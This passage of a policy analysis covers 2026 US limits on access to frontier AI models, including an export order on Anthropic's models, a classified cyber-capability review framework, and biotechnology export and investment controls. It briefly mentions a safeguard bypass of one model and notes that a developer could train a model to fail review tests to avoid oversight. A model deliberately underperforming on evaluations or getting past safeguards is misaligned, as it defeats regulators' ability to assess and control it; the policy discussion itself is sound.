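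That supports a short pause better than an 18-day one. Anthropic's technical staff met officials on 15 June, and comparing Fable 5's results with those of other models should not have taken two more weeks. Anthropic might also have been able to send all cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 in the meantime and keep Fable 5 available for everything else. Neither side has publicly explained why a narrower step would not have been enough.

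A halt can also give defenders time. UK AISI describes the months before open models catch up as a chance for organizations to use the best closed models to find and fix flaws in their own systems. But defenders need access to those models, and the June order took Mythos 5 away from the organizations that were using it for this purpose. The exemption of 26 June restored access only for selected American organizations. The foreign organizations that protect what Helberg called "the critical infrastructure of our allies" had to wait longer.

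Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some frontier models may warrant export limits, doubted the administration's motives. He told CyberScoop that it had repeatedly been willing to weaken other export controls and was openly hostile to Anthropic. Such doubts help explain why the government's unpublished evidence persuaded so few outsiders, though they do not show that the security concern was false.

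### What defenders, staff and customers lost

The argument that other models can do the same work as Fable 5 applies to defenders too. If a security team could get the same help from GPT-5.5, losing Fable 5 for 18 days did it little harm. Critics of the order cannot consistently claim both that Fable 5 gave attackers no special advantage and that ordinary defenders badly needed it.

The argument does not work for Mythos 5. Vetted defenders could use all of its abilities, while an attacker with Amazon's bypass could reach only what Fable 5 let through. If Anthropic is right about the bypass, the order took away abilities that only defenders had. If the government was right that a better bypass would soon follow, the order also kept those abilities from future attackers. The defenders' loss is hard to measure because a flaw that a team missed in June leaves no record until someone exploits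 it.

Moussouris compared the order with earlier controls that hurt defenders. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, so companies shipped browsers and web services with weaker encryption that attackers could break. Later, the first version of international controls on "intrusion software" would have required researchers to get licenses to urgently warn each other about flaws. She helped renegotiate those rules. She also expects other American developers to add overly sensitive filters to avoid similar orders, so the order could also hurt people who never used Fable 5.

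Inside Anthropic, the order affected many foreign-born employees who needed the models for their work, Axios reported.

Customers had to plan for a new kind of risk. A company that had built Fable 5 into its software lost it in one evening. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls based on users' nationality. A hospital with staff from 20 countries, for example, might have to collect citizenship records before letting a nurse use a chatbot. The order ended before most companies had to do this, but a later one could require it at short notice.

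### What the order cost with allies

The leaders of the Group of Seven (G7), a club of large democratic economies, met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, just after the order took effect. At a lunch with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off ...", it would damage both the economies that build on American AI and the American companies, according to the National Law Review. According to an Associated Press report carried by WOKV, he made a forceful plea for the United States not to keep the most advanced AI to itself.

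European officials were already worried about an American "kill switch", and the order gave them a real example. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI takes centre stage at G7* that the order boosted the European campaign for technological independence. The G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to a wire report on Euronext. Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reported that Macron had discussed options with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

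Allies have few good alternatives to American models. The National Law Review notes that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI, and that many national AI projects build on American or Chinese models. A European company that wants a model Washington cannot turn off may therefore choose a Chinese one that it can download. That would undermine the administration's goal of keeping American AI ahead. In mid-2026, Chinese models already handled about 61 percent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a large service that connects customers to different models. But customers may choose these models because they are cheap, so the figure does not show how many left American models because of the order.

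The European Union's experience with Mythos 5 shows how slowly access can return. Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in late May, after the EU lobbied for it. The two sides still had to settle the terms, including what access Anthropic would get to EU systems through the model, according to *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos“*, a report in the Lithuanian newspaper Kauno diena. The order then made the talks harder.

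The European Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had access to Anthropic's Mythos model and was testing it. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) measures the three-month delay from the model's release to selected partners in June. By September Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, but neither ENISA nor UK AISI got it, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

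The order caused only part of this delay. It was in force for 18 of the roughly 100 days between the offer and the announcement, and the talks had been difficult before it. But Anthropic was still coordinating with the U.S. government over foreign partners after the order ended, so Washington's influence outlasted the license requirement. *UE obține acces la Mythos 5* (Sfrijan, 2026) reports that ENISA had meanwhile received OpenAI's most advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra. This suggests that the delay had more to do with Anthropic's situation than with a general American policy of keeping such models from Europe.

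## How has Washington limited access without an export order?

Officials have also limited access to frontier models by asking developers to withhold them. Ignoring a request is not a crime, but a request can shut out more people than an export order because it can cover Americans. In June 2026 OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 from the general public at the government's request, and in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British government testers. In an executive order of 2 June, ten days before the Commerce Department sent its first letter to Anthropic, President Trump had described a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models.

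### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Trump had refused to sign an earlier version because he disliked the text. He canceled an Oval Office event with technology executives on 21 May and told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to PBS News. The signed order cut the government's time to review a model before its release from 90 days in earlier drafts to 30, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*.

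The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) deals only with hacking in its part on frontier models. It requires agencies to develop classified tests of what models can do in cyberattacks and cyber defense, and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides which models qualify. A model that could help design a biological virus but was poor at finding software flaws would not qualify.

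The order then calls for agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under this framework, a developer could ask whether a model it is building is covered. If so, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and could work with officials to choose those partners.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, although many news reports describe them as a wait before public release. If a developer gives officials a covered model on 1 March, it might give the model to selected banks and hospitals on 31 March and to the public some weeks after that. The order sets no limit on the second stage. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* asks what happens when the review time runs out. The order does not say whether a developer may go ahead if officials are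 still worried on day 31.

The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work. Commerce has only a consulting role, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but in practice it has done much more. Its testing group, CAISI, examines the models, and its secretary has dealt directly with the companies.

The order says that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. The White House also said on social media that it was not overseeing models and called such oversight "government overreach", according to the law firm King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*.

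This promise does not limit Commerce's existing power over exports. The clause prevents anyone from reading a licensing power into that section, but another clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law. Commerce Secretary Lutnick could therefore require licenses for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without contradicting the text. Anthropic could not have sued to enforce the promise either, because the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

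A voluntary scheme can also miss the models that matter most. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The scheme also fits open-weight models badly, because a developer that posts its weights for everyone on the same day has no release to trusted partners, so it is unclear when its 30 days would begin.

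### GPT-5.6 and the choice of customers

OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 in late June, more than a month before the framework was due. On 24 June, chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government had asked the company to start with a small group of partners, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which summarizes a report in The Information. The request came out of talks with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. After OpenAI told senior officials that it planned a limited release, Lutnick reportedly called Altman and warned him not to go ahead without approval from more agencies.

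The limited release began on 26 June. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it would offer its new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and two smaller models to a few trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". These partners could use the models through OpenAI's programming interface and its coding tool, Codex, but ChatGPT users had to wait.

OpenAI's post and Altman's memo differ on how much control the government had. The post's wording could mean that OpenAI chose its own partners and only told officials who they were. Altman wrote in the memo to staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". His public comment fits the memo better. He wrote on X that safety testing was not a bad idea, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", as quoted in *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed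 doors*, a Reuters report on TechCentral.

Once testing is finished, everyone can get the same product, but choosing who gets access first gives some companies an advantage in the meantime. A bank that cannot use GPT-5.6 to look for flaws in its systems stays exposed longer than a competitor that can, and it may never learn why it was left out. Altman's objection applies beyond the events of June, because the executive order invites officials to help select the trusted partners.

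Officials had a reason to be cautious about Sol. The abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had already worried them, and OpenAI said Sol was competitive with that model on ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, while writing about a third as much text. But OpenAI also said that Sol had not produced a complete working attack on the Chrome or Firefox code on its own, and it placed the model below the "Critical" level in its internal safety policy.

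On 7 July, Axios reported that Commerce had approved a broad release of GPT-5.6. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to CNA's *OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports*. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reports that CAISI had run more tests in the meantime and that OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The public got the models on 9 July, 13 days after the selected partners.

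The delay was shorter than Anthropic's 18 days and did less damage. Nobody had yet built GPT-5.6 into a product, so nobody suddenly lost a tool. OpenAI also did not have to sort its users by nationality, since it started from a list of customers. However, an American start-up that was not on the list could not use GPT-5.6, whereas the June 2026 order formally restricted only foreign users.

OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and foreign partners. The company cooperated because it thought doing so was the best way to reach a wide release within weeks. The release did come within weeks, but it is unknown what would have happened if OpenAI had refused.

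### The unpublished review framework

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, and a White House official confirmed this two days later without giving details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the tests and the threshold are classified. The framework is unclassified, but the White House did not release it. An official told Axios that the government would not necessarily publish an unclassified framework, according to the Croatian news site tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*.

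OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had commented on a draft of the framework. On 4 August, officials discussed it in Washington with invitees including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to Fortune (2026). Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports, citing people familiar with the plans, that even the largest developers had not seen the details of the final version before that meeting. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the tests the government was already running.

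Much of the rest has to be inferred from the executive order, which called for rules on confidentiality, security, insider threats and intellectual property. A developer also needs to know how long a review usually takes, who can ask for changes to a model, and what it can do if it thinks the testers are wrong.

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, was an early test of the review process. Altman said in early September that OpenAI had submitted Astra for review and that the process had been "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. CBS notes that neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's results or even disclose that it took place, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials asked OpenAI to change Astra or used all 30 days. Altman's remark is some evidence that the process can work for a large company with staff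 to spare, but a company that expects more reviews has little reason to criticize one in public.

Keeping the tests secret is easy to defend. If the government announced, for example, that a model becomes "covered" when it completes 12 of 20 named attacks, a developer could avoid review by training its model to fail a few of them, and a foreign intelligence service would learn which attacks the NSA takes most seriously. This argument doesn't justify keeping the procedure secret, because an adversary gains almost nothing from knowing which office makes the decision or how a company can object to it.

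Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to Trump on 9 September, asked him to publish the White House's AI framework. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, signed the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, and 26 other organizations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress. They accepted that he might have to withhold some parts for national security or confidentiality, but said the government must disclose its "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details". They argued that early access gives officials "the power to deny or restrict access for the general public".

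The groups also said that a framework known only to the largest companies would help those companies keep their lead. The Next Web reported that the August preview had largely excluded smaller and open-source developers. A small firm with a model that is unusually good at finding flaws could still ask the government whether the model is covered, but it would have to decide whether to take part without knowing what that involves, while its larger competitors had read a draft.

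Tim Harper of CDT told CBS that the public has "a right to know what the government's interpretation of the law is". The nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework and the legal authority behind it, and sued in September to enforce the request, Semafor reported. The White House had not published the framework by 10 September.

Five Democratic senators had raised the problem with the administration on 3 August in a letter to six senior officials, the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly wrote that frontier models could pose serious risks and that the government should be able to act quickly, but they objected to an "ad hoc and unpredictable approach". Their nine questions covered the standards for restricting a model, the legal basis for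 those standards, and how a company could give evidence or appeal. They also asked how officials would distinguish "isolated jailbreaks" from abilities that create an unacceptable risk, and how they would treat developers with similar models alike.

The senators also feared that unpredictable restrictions would push customers toward Chinese models. They noted that a Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after Anthropic switched off its models. This is weak evidence because a share price can rise for many reasons.

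### British access to new models

The White House also used a request to limit foreign governments' testing of American models. In late September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until the U.S. government had tested them. The institute had routinely tested frontier models before release, under voluntary arrangements with developers. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

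A senior U.S. official told Politico that the White House wanted to review the models and secure American systems before partners received them. The official said "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

The stated reason makes some sense. If a new model can find unknown flaws, each additional organization with access is another place from which someone might misuse or leak it, and American agencies would want to repair their own systems first. But UK AISI is an unlikely source of a leak compared with the many private companies that get early access. It also helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, so denying it access to new models removes experienced testers who might find a weakness that American officials missed.

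The request may have mattered most for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September. Anthropic did not give it to UK AISI and said it was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee that no organization outside the United States had the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. But UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

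These two facts are hard to explain with a single policy. If the White House only wanted to go first, UK AISI could have tested Astra after the Americans and still finished before the public release. But then Mythos 5.1 should have reached Britain soon after American organizations began using it, and three weeks later it had not. Officials may have wanted extra time to fix American systems, which has no obvious end point. Anthropic may also have had its own reasons. The company declined to comment on Politico's report, though its launch post had said it was working with the U.S. government to widen access to domestic and foreign partners, according to *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* on the Greek site enikos.gr.

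The White House then changed its position, and on 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give UK AISI early access without displeasing the administration. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* repeats the Telegraph's explanation that the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change.

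If that is right, diplomacy ended the restriction without anyone having to show that the security concern had gone away. The reports also don't make clear whether UK AISI can now test models at the same time as the Americans or must still test after them. With an export order, a company can at least read the letter to see what has changed.

### The White House accord of 29 September

The accord that Trump signed with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia on 29 September has little to do with access so far. It calls on each company to set up four layers of control and audit and to monitor what its models can do and whether they keep to their set goals, according to *בכירי חברות ה-AI חתמו על הסכם עם טראמפ* on the Israeli site ynet.

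The companies met Trump's AI task force on 3 December and agreed on a timetable, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a process for internal controls. These controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and a committee of each company's board "will aim" to meet by then to review compliance.

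These commitments mainly cover what a model does inside the company's own systems and beyond them, and none decides who may use it. They could affect access later, because an auditor's report might give officials grounds to ask for a delay. It might equally give a developer independent evidence that a delay was unnecessary, which Anthropic lacked on 12 June.

The task force has also used firmer language, saying on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to Reuters. It is unclear what law, if any, would let the task force punish a developer that did not.

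### Whether a developer can refuse

Requests have advantages over export orders. Officials can make one in a phone call and drop it as easily, as they did with Britain. They can tailor it to a particular model or a list of customers, and can restrict a model before it is released. They also do not need to argue that using a hosted model counts as an export. If the June 2026 order exceeded the law, as several lawyers believe, a request avoids that legal problem while still getting the government a short delay to run tests.

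All of this depends on the developer being free to refuse. The executive order says developers are free to do so, and there is no public evidence that an official threatened OpenAI with an export order. OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to cooperate, since it was helping to design the framework and wanted good relations with the people who would run it.

But Altman had just seen a request to Anthropic become an order within a day. Lutnick, who signed that order, telephoned him less than two weeks later, before OpenAI's release, and Altman would have thought of export controls even if Lutnick did not mention them. The five senators evidently had this kind of pressure in mind when they asked what legal authority officials rely on when they request changes to a model and present an export control as the alternative.

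Anthropic had even less freedom in September because Commerce had reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if the company broke its commitments, which covered the release of future models such as Mythos 5.1. Anthropic could have given Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI without breaking any published rule, but it could not be sure that Commerce would agree.

A request is also harder to challenge in court than an order. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over Fable 5, could point to a letter from the Commerce Secretary and the laws he cited. A start-up shut out of GPT-5.6 would have had to show that the government was responsible for OpenAI's decision. OpenAI was formally free to give the start-up access at any time, so the government could say that it had restricted nobody.

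Congress may be able to find out more than customers can. Democrats won majorities in the House and Senate in November, and lawmakers have promised to investigate AI companies and the industry's ties to the White House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). From January, their committees will be able to subpoena the framework and the records of what officials asked each company to do.

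## What does U.S. law already control where AI meets biotechnology?

BIS controls exports of dangerous organisms, of machines that can make their DNA, and of some instruments that biologists use to collect data. It has no rule specifically for AI models used in biology. The White House's voluntary review of frontier models deals only with hacking, so it does not cover biology either.

A general-purpose model such as Claude Fable 5 can help biologists by explaining a laboratory method or suggesting why an experiment failed. A biological design tool is a specialized model that learns from biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, and predicts or designs molecules. A drug company might use such a tool to design a vaccine, and a weapons program might use the same tool to look for a virus that the vaccine does not stop.

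### Pathogens and the knowledge to make them

ECCN 1C351 on the Commerce Control List covers named viruses, bacteria and toxins that harm people or animals, including Ebola virus, anthrax and ricin. Neighboring entries cover plant diseases and the genetic elements (stretches of DNA or RNA) that make the listed organisms dangerous. An American laboratory generally needs a license to send any of these abroad, even to Canada. BIS puts many medical products under an entry with much looser controls, so a foreign clinic can buy a wrinkle treatment made from botulinum toxin.

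ECCN 1E001, the entry closest to what a chatbot might reveal, covers technology for developing or producing the listed organisms. A company whose model gives a user in Germany an unpublished method for growing a listed virus has arguably exported controlled technology. But much of this knowledge is already in scientific journals, which puts it outside the EAR. The law is less clear about a model that combines scattered published facts into a method nobody has written down.

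These entries depend on lists of known organisms, but a design tool may propose a toxin that is on no list. The State Department's list of military items covers agents modified to cause more casualties, though this coverage depends on the maker's purpose.

### DNA synthesizers and their software

A digital DNA sequence can't harm anyone until someone makes the molecule, and U.S. export controls cover some of the machines that can make it. ECCN 2B352 covers automated machines designed to make stretches of DNA or RNA longer than 1,500 letters, with an error rate below 5 percent, in a single run.

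In 2020, BIS proposed controlling the software that runs these machines because people could use it to produce pathogens and toxins "without the need to acquire controlled genetic elements and organisms" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2020). A group that could not get a virus sample might build the virus from its genome sequence. The Australia Group, whose members coordinate controls against chemical and biological weapons, agreed to cover such software in May 2021. BIS added the software to its own control list that October as ECCN 2D352.

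According to International Trade Insights' *BIS imposes new export restrictions on software for biological equipment* (2021), the restrictions apply to software only if it was designed for the listed synthesizers and can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data.

Most biological design tools meet neither condition in full. Evo 2, a model that the Arc Institute released in February 2025, can propose new DNA sequences, but its developers did not design it to run a synthesizer. They also published its weights, which puts them outside the EAR. If a manufacturer built a similar closed model into its synthesizer's control program, so that customers could ask for a gene by function and have the machine make it, that program would probably need a license for countries outside the Australia Group. The manufacturer might avoid the license requirement for the model by selling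 it separately and letting customers copy the sequences into the synthesizer.

BIS also extended a related entry, 2E001, to the technology for developing this software (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2021). According to Mondaq's *Department of Commerce expands export controls related to certain life sciences software*, this technology could include proprietary algorithms. If so, the unpublished weights of a model made for this software might also need a license, but those of a general research tool would not.

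### Instruments that supply data for AI

In January 2025, BIS went a step further back and controlled machines that produce data from which an AI model might learn. BIS's *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025) created ECCN 3A069 for two kinds of instruments:

- Flow cytometers measure several features of individual cells as they pass through a beam of light. The entry covers those with at least 26 detectors or channels, and those specially designed to analyze the full spectrum of light from each cell.
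- Liquid chromatography mass spectrometers separate a mixture and weigh its molecules to identify them. The entry covers those specially designed for "top-down" proteomics, the study of whole proteins without first cutting them into pieces.

Many close allies can buy the instruments without a license. BIS reviews applications for China under a presumption of denial and most others case by case. It expected the rule to add about 1,170 licenses a year. The rule excludes instruments that the Food and Drug Administration has cleared or exempted as medical devices, which protects many hospital purchases but not university research.

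BIS reasoned that the instruments produce large, high-quality datasets, which a rival country could use to train AI systems that could help it develop military technology. BIS's examples were human performance enhancement, brain-machine interfaces, new synthetic materials "and possibly biological weapons".

The claim about data is sound, because these instruments are designed to produce detailed measurements of cells and proteins. The connection between the data and dangerous models is weaker. Evo 2 and similar tools are trained on DNA sequences, which come from sequencing machines that ECCN 3A069 does not cover. Large public databases also hold genomes and protein structures that anyone can use for training.

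BIS offered little public evidence for the military part of its argument. It quoted a U.S. intelligence assessment that AI and biotechnology together could produce new threats. Its press release, *Commerce Implements New Controls to Address National Security Risks Related to Biotechnology* (2025), mentions evidence that certain countries are pursuing a military advantage this way. Neither document names a military model trained on data from such instruments.

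The control is also easy to work around. A Chinese institute could send samples to a laboratory in another country and receive the results by email, because BIS controlled the instruments and the know-how for making them, but not the data. Instruments already in China can keep producing data. In its rule, BIS mentions no agreement with other countries like the one behind the synthesizer software control, so foreign manufacturers outside the EAR's reach may be able to supply China. The control could still slow a military laboratory that needs its own machines, but it is an indirect way to limit what AI can do.

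### Americans' biological data and named recipients

The Justice Department controls some biological data directly through its Bulk Sensitive Data Rule, which took effect in April 2025 and covers dealings with China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. According to Mondaq, the rule bans certain transfers of genetic and similar data on as few as 100 Americans, even if a company has removed their names. This can keep American patients' data out of foreign medical models, but the rule doesn't cover viral genomes, which matter more for weapons.

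Other controls depend on the recipient. In December 2021, BIS put China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and 11 of its research institutes on the Entity List, citing their use of biotechnology for the Chinese military. An American company needs a license to send them any item subject to the EAR, which should include the unpublished weights of a biological design tool.

### The lower compute threshold for biology

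The United States briefly had a reporting threshold for biological models themselves. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order did not stop developers from exporting these models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

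The rule of thumb used earlier for training computation gives this estimate for Evo 2, which has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA:

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 operations

That is about 22 times the biology threshold but only about 2% of the general one. Evo 2 came out a month after Trump revoked the order.

A smaller model trained only on biology can matter more in that field than a larger chatbot, because much of a chatbot's training covers other subjects, such as law, cooking and computer code. Some dangerous biological skills are also narrow. For example, a tool can be good at predicting which changes to a virus would help it escape people's antibodies without being able to write a sentence.

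Such tools are also within reach of many more developers. A laboratory running 100 Nvidia H100 chips at 40 percent of their peak speed can perform 10^23 operations in about 29 days, but would need about 80 years to perform 10^26.

The lower threshold also had weaknesses. It applied equally to models of crop genes and models of human viruses. A developer could train a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion nucleotides and stay just under the threshold, at 8.4 × 10^22 operations, even if every sequence came from a dangerous virus.

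The lower threshold could also miss models trained on a mixture of data. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and uses 40 percent of them, or 2 × 10^25, on biological sequences. That is about nine times Evo 2's total. But if "mainly" means more than half, the lower threshold would not apply, and the model would also fall below the general threshold.

Users still need laboratory skill to make and test what a design tool produces. A general-purpose model may help more with that practical work, so the government had reason to want reports on both.

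### What remains of the threshold

Nothing has replaced the reporting requirement. The AI Diffusion Rule set no lower threshold for biological models, so a closed version of Evo 2 would not have needed a license under it.

Investment law still uses a similar threshold. Since January 2025, the Treasury has banned certain American investments in Chinese companies that develop powerful AI. Holland & Knight's *Outbound And Down* (2026) reports that the ban starts at 10^24 operations for AI systems trained primarily on biological sequence data. An American fund therefore could not buy a stake in a Shanghai company that was developing an equivalent of Evo 2. The ban does not stop an American developer from sending its model to that company.

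On 22 October 2026, the Treasury proposed a rule that would drop its compute thresholds and extend the investment ban to Chinese companies developing any AI system. According to National Law Review's *Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Bans Biotech and Chinese AI*, the Treasury's reason is that no single measure identifies advanced models. Developers can also improve a model with synthetic data or new kinds of training after the main run. This is a fair criticism of compute thresholds, but the proposed rule would stop distinguishing strong models from weak ones. The current thresholds stay in force until the Treasury finishes the new rule, according to National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes Expansion of the Outbound Investment Program* (2026).

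### The proposed ban on investing in Chinese biotechnology

The same proposal would add biotechnology to the banned sectors. It would implement the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act) of December 2025, which names five technologies and lets the Treasury add others that support a rival's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber abilities. The ban would apply to companies tied to China and a few other countries, including Russia and Iran.

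Arnold & Porter's *U.S. Treasury Department And China’s MOFCOM Propose Restrictions On Biotechnology Transactions* (2026) finds the definition much broader than the "advanced or sensitive" biotechnologies the Treasury says it is worried about. The definition covers the use of biological systems to make almost any medicine. An American fund could not invest in a Chinese company that uses bacteria to make ordinary insulin. American drug companies could still license molecules from Chinese ones, as long as the deal did not include a stake or a joint venture.

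Several parts of Treasury's proposed ban on outbound biotechnology investment come closer to AI. The ban would cover makers of DNA sequencers, which BIS left out of its 2025 equipment rule. It would also cover developers of "certain computational or bioinformatics tools" and of software for automated laboratories, according to National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act*. According to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion Of Outbound Investment Rules To Restrict US Investments* (2026), the proposal covers work on novel agents and toxins that can cause death or disease, as well as those on existing government lists. That wording would include a toxin designed with AI, but the proposal would only block investment in such work.

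The Treasury's reasons for the proposal include biological weapons, supply chains and rivals' efforts to build up their own industries. In the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *New Biotech Investment Rules Help Stop CCP Takeover of Medicine Supply Chains* (2026), the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the proposal as a step toward medicines "researched, developed, and made in America". Its broad coverage of medicines serves that industrial aim better than it prevents weapons, because blocking American investment in an insulin factory does little to keep anyone from making a dangerous pathogen.

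The Treasury acknowledged that restrictions could harm public health or American companies and asked for comments on that risk. BioSpace's *US explores China biotech restrictions, exempts licensing deals* quotes John Crowley, head of the industry group Biotechnology Innovation Organization, as saying, "We cannot restrict our way to success." The article notes that China had proposed limits on transfers of its own biotechnology a week earlier.

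Comments on the draft regulations are due by 7 December 2026, and the Treasury must issue final rules by 13 March 2027, according to Jones Day's *Treasury Draft Regulations Would Prohibit Certain U.S. Investments in Biotech Sector* (2026). Congress may go further. In August, Senators Pete Ricketts and Elissa Slotkin introduced the Biotech Investment National Security Act, which would subject investment in rivals' biotechnology to review under the COINS Act, according to Bergeson and Hutton (2026). The bill would also extend screening to licensing deals.

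### The BIOSECURE Act

The BIOSECURE Act, also from December 2025, will bar federal agencies from buying equipment or services from a "biotechnology company of concern", and from hiring contractors that use that equipment or those services for federal work (McMillin, 2026, *The BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law In The United States*). The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) must publish the first list of these companies by 18 December 2026.

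Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026) reported on 26 November that the list had not yet been published and that the bans would probably start in mid to late 2028. Existing contracts could continue until about 2033. The delay reflects how much American companies depend on Chinese ones. In a 2024 survey of 124 biopharmaceutical companies, 79 percent had at least one contract or product with a China-based or Chinese-owned manufacturer.

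The Act covers sequencers, their software and biological data services, so it could reduce the data that Chinese companies collect through federally funded work. It does not restrict exports of American models or anyone's use of them.

A dispute over WuXi AppTec, a large Chinese research and manufacturing contractor, shows how a poorly supported listing can do harm. On 8 June, the Pentagon added WuXi to a list of Chinese military companies, which is one route onto the OMB list. Customers canceled contracts within weeks. In August, a court blocked the designation. The Pentagon had relied partly on a "5.32% stake" held by a state aviation company's fund, but that figure was the share of the fund's portfolio invested in WuXi. The fund owned about 0.001 percent of the company, according to National Law Review's *BIOSECURE Act Update*. OMB can still put WuXi on its list by another route.

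### No known export order on biological abilities

No public U.S. export order appears to target the biological abilities of a general-purpose model, or any biological design tool. Mondaq's August 2026 survey of biotechnology restrictions mentions none, but this is weak evidence because the survey leaves out the 2025 equipment rule and BIS can send is-informed letters privately. The June 2026 order cut foreign users off from Fable 5's help with biology only because it covered the whole model.

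The table shows what this means for an American company that has developed a closed biological design tool and also sells laboratory equipment.

| What the company does | Does it need an export license? |
|---|---|
| Sends the model's weights to a drug company in Brazil | Usually not |
| Lets the Brazilian company use the model on American servers | Usually not |
| Posts the weights for anyone to download | No |
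| Sends the weights to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences | Yes |
| Sends the weights to a buyer it knows is making biological weapons | Yes, in any country |
| Sells a synthesizer covered by 2B352 to the Brazilian company | Yes |
| Sells a research cytometer with 30 detectors to a Chinese university | Yes, and BIS will probably refuse |

The best argument for this arrangement is that a design becomes dangerous only when someone makes it, and BIS already controls much of the equipment and material needed to make it. But export controls do not stop someone who already has a synthesizer or uses one inside the United States. Officials also have no routine chance under this arrangement to examine a powerful design tool before it goes abroad.

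BIS could restrict closed weights without new legislation. Section 744.4 of the EAR lets it require a license when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will contribute to biological weapons. That section would suit a dangerous design tool better than the military-intelligence provision Commerce used in June, though it would not settle whether hosted access is an export. An open tool such as Evo 2 is harder to control, because the main limit left in export law is the ban on Americans knowingly helping someone make biological weapons.

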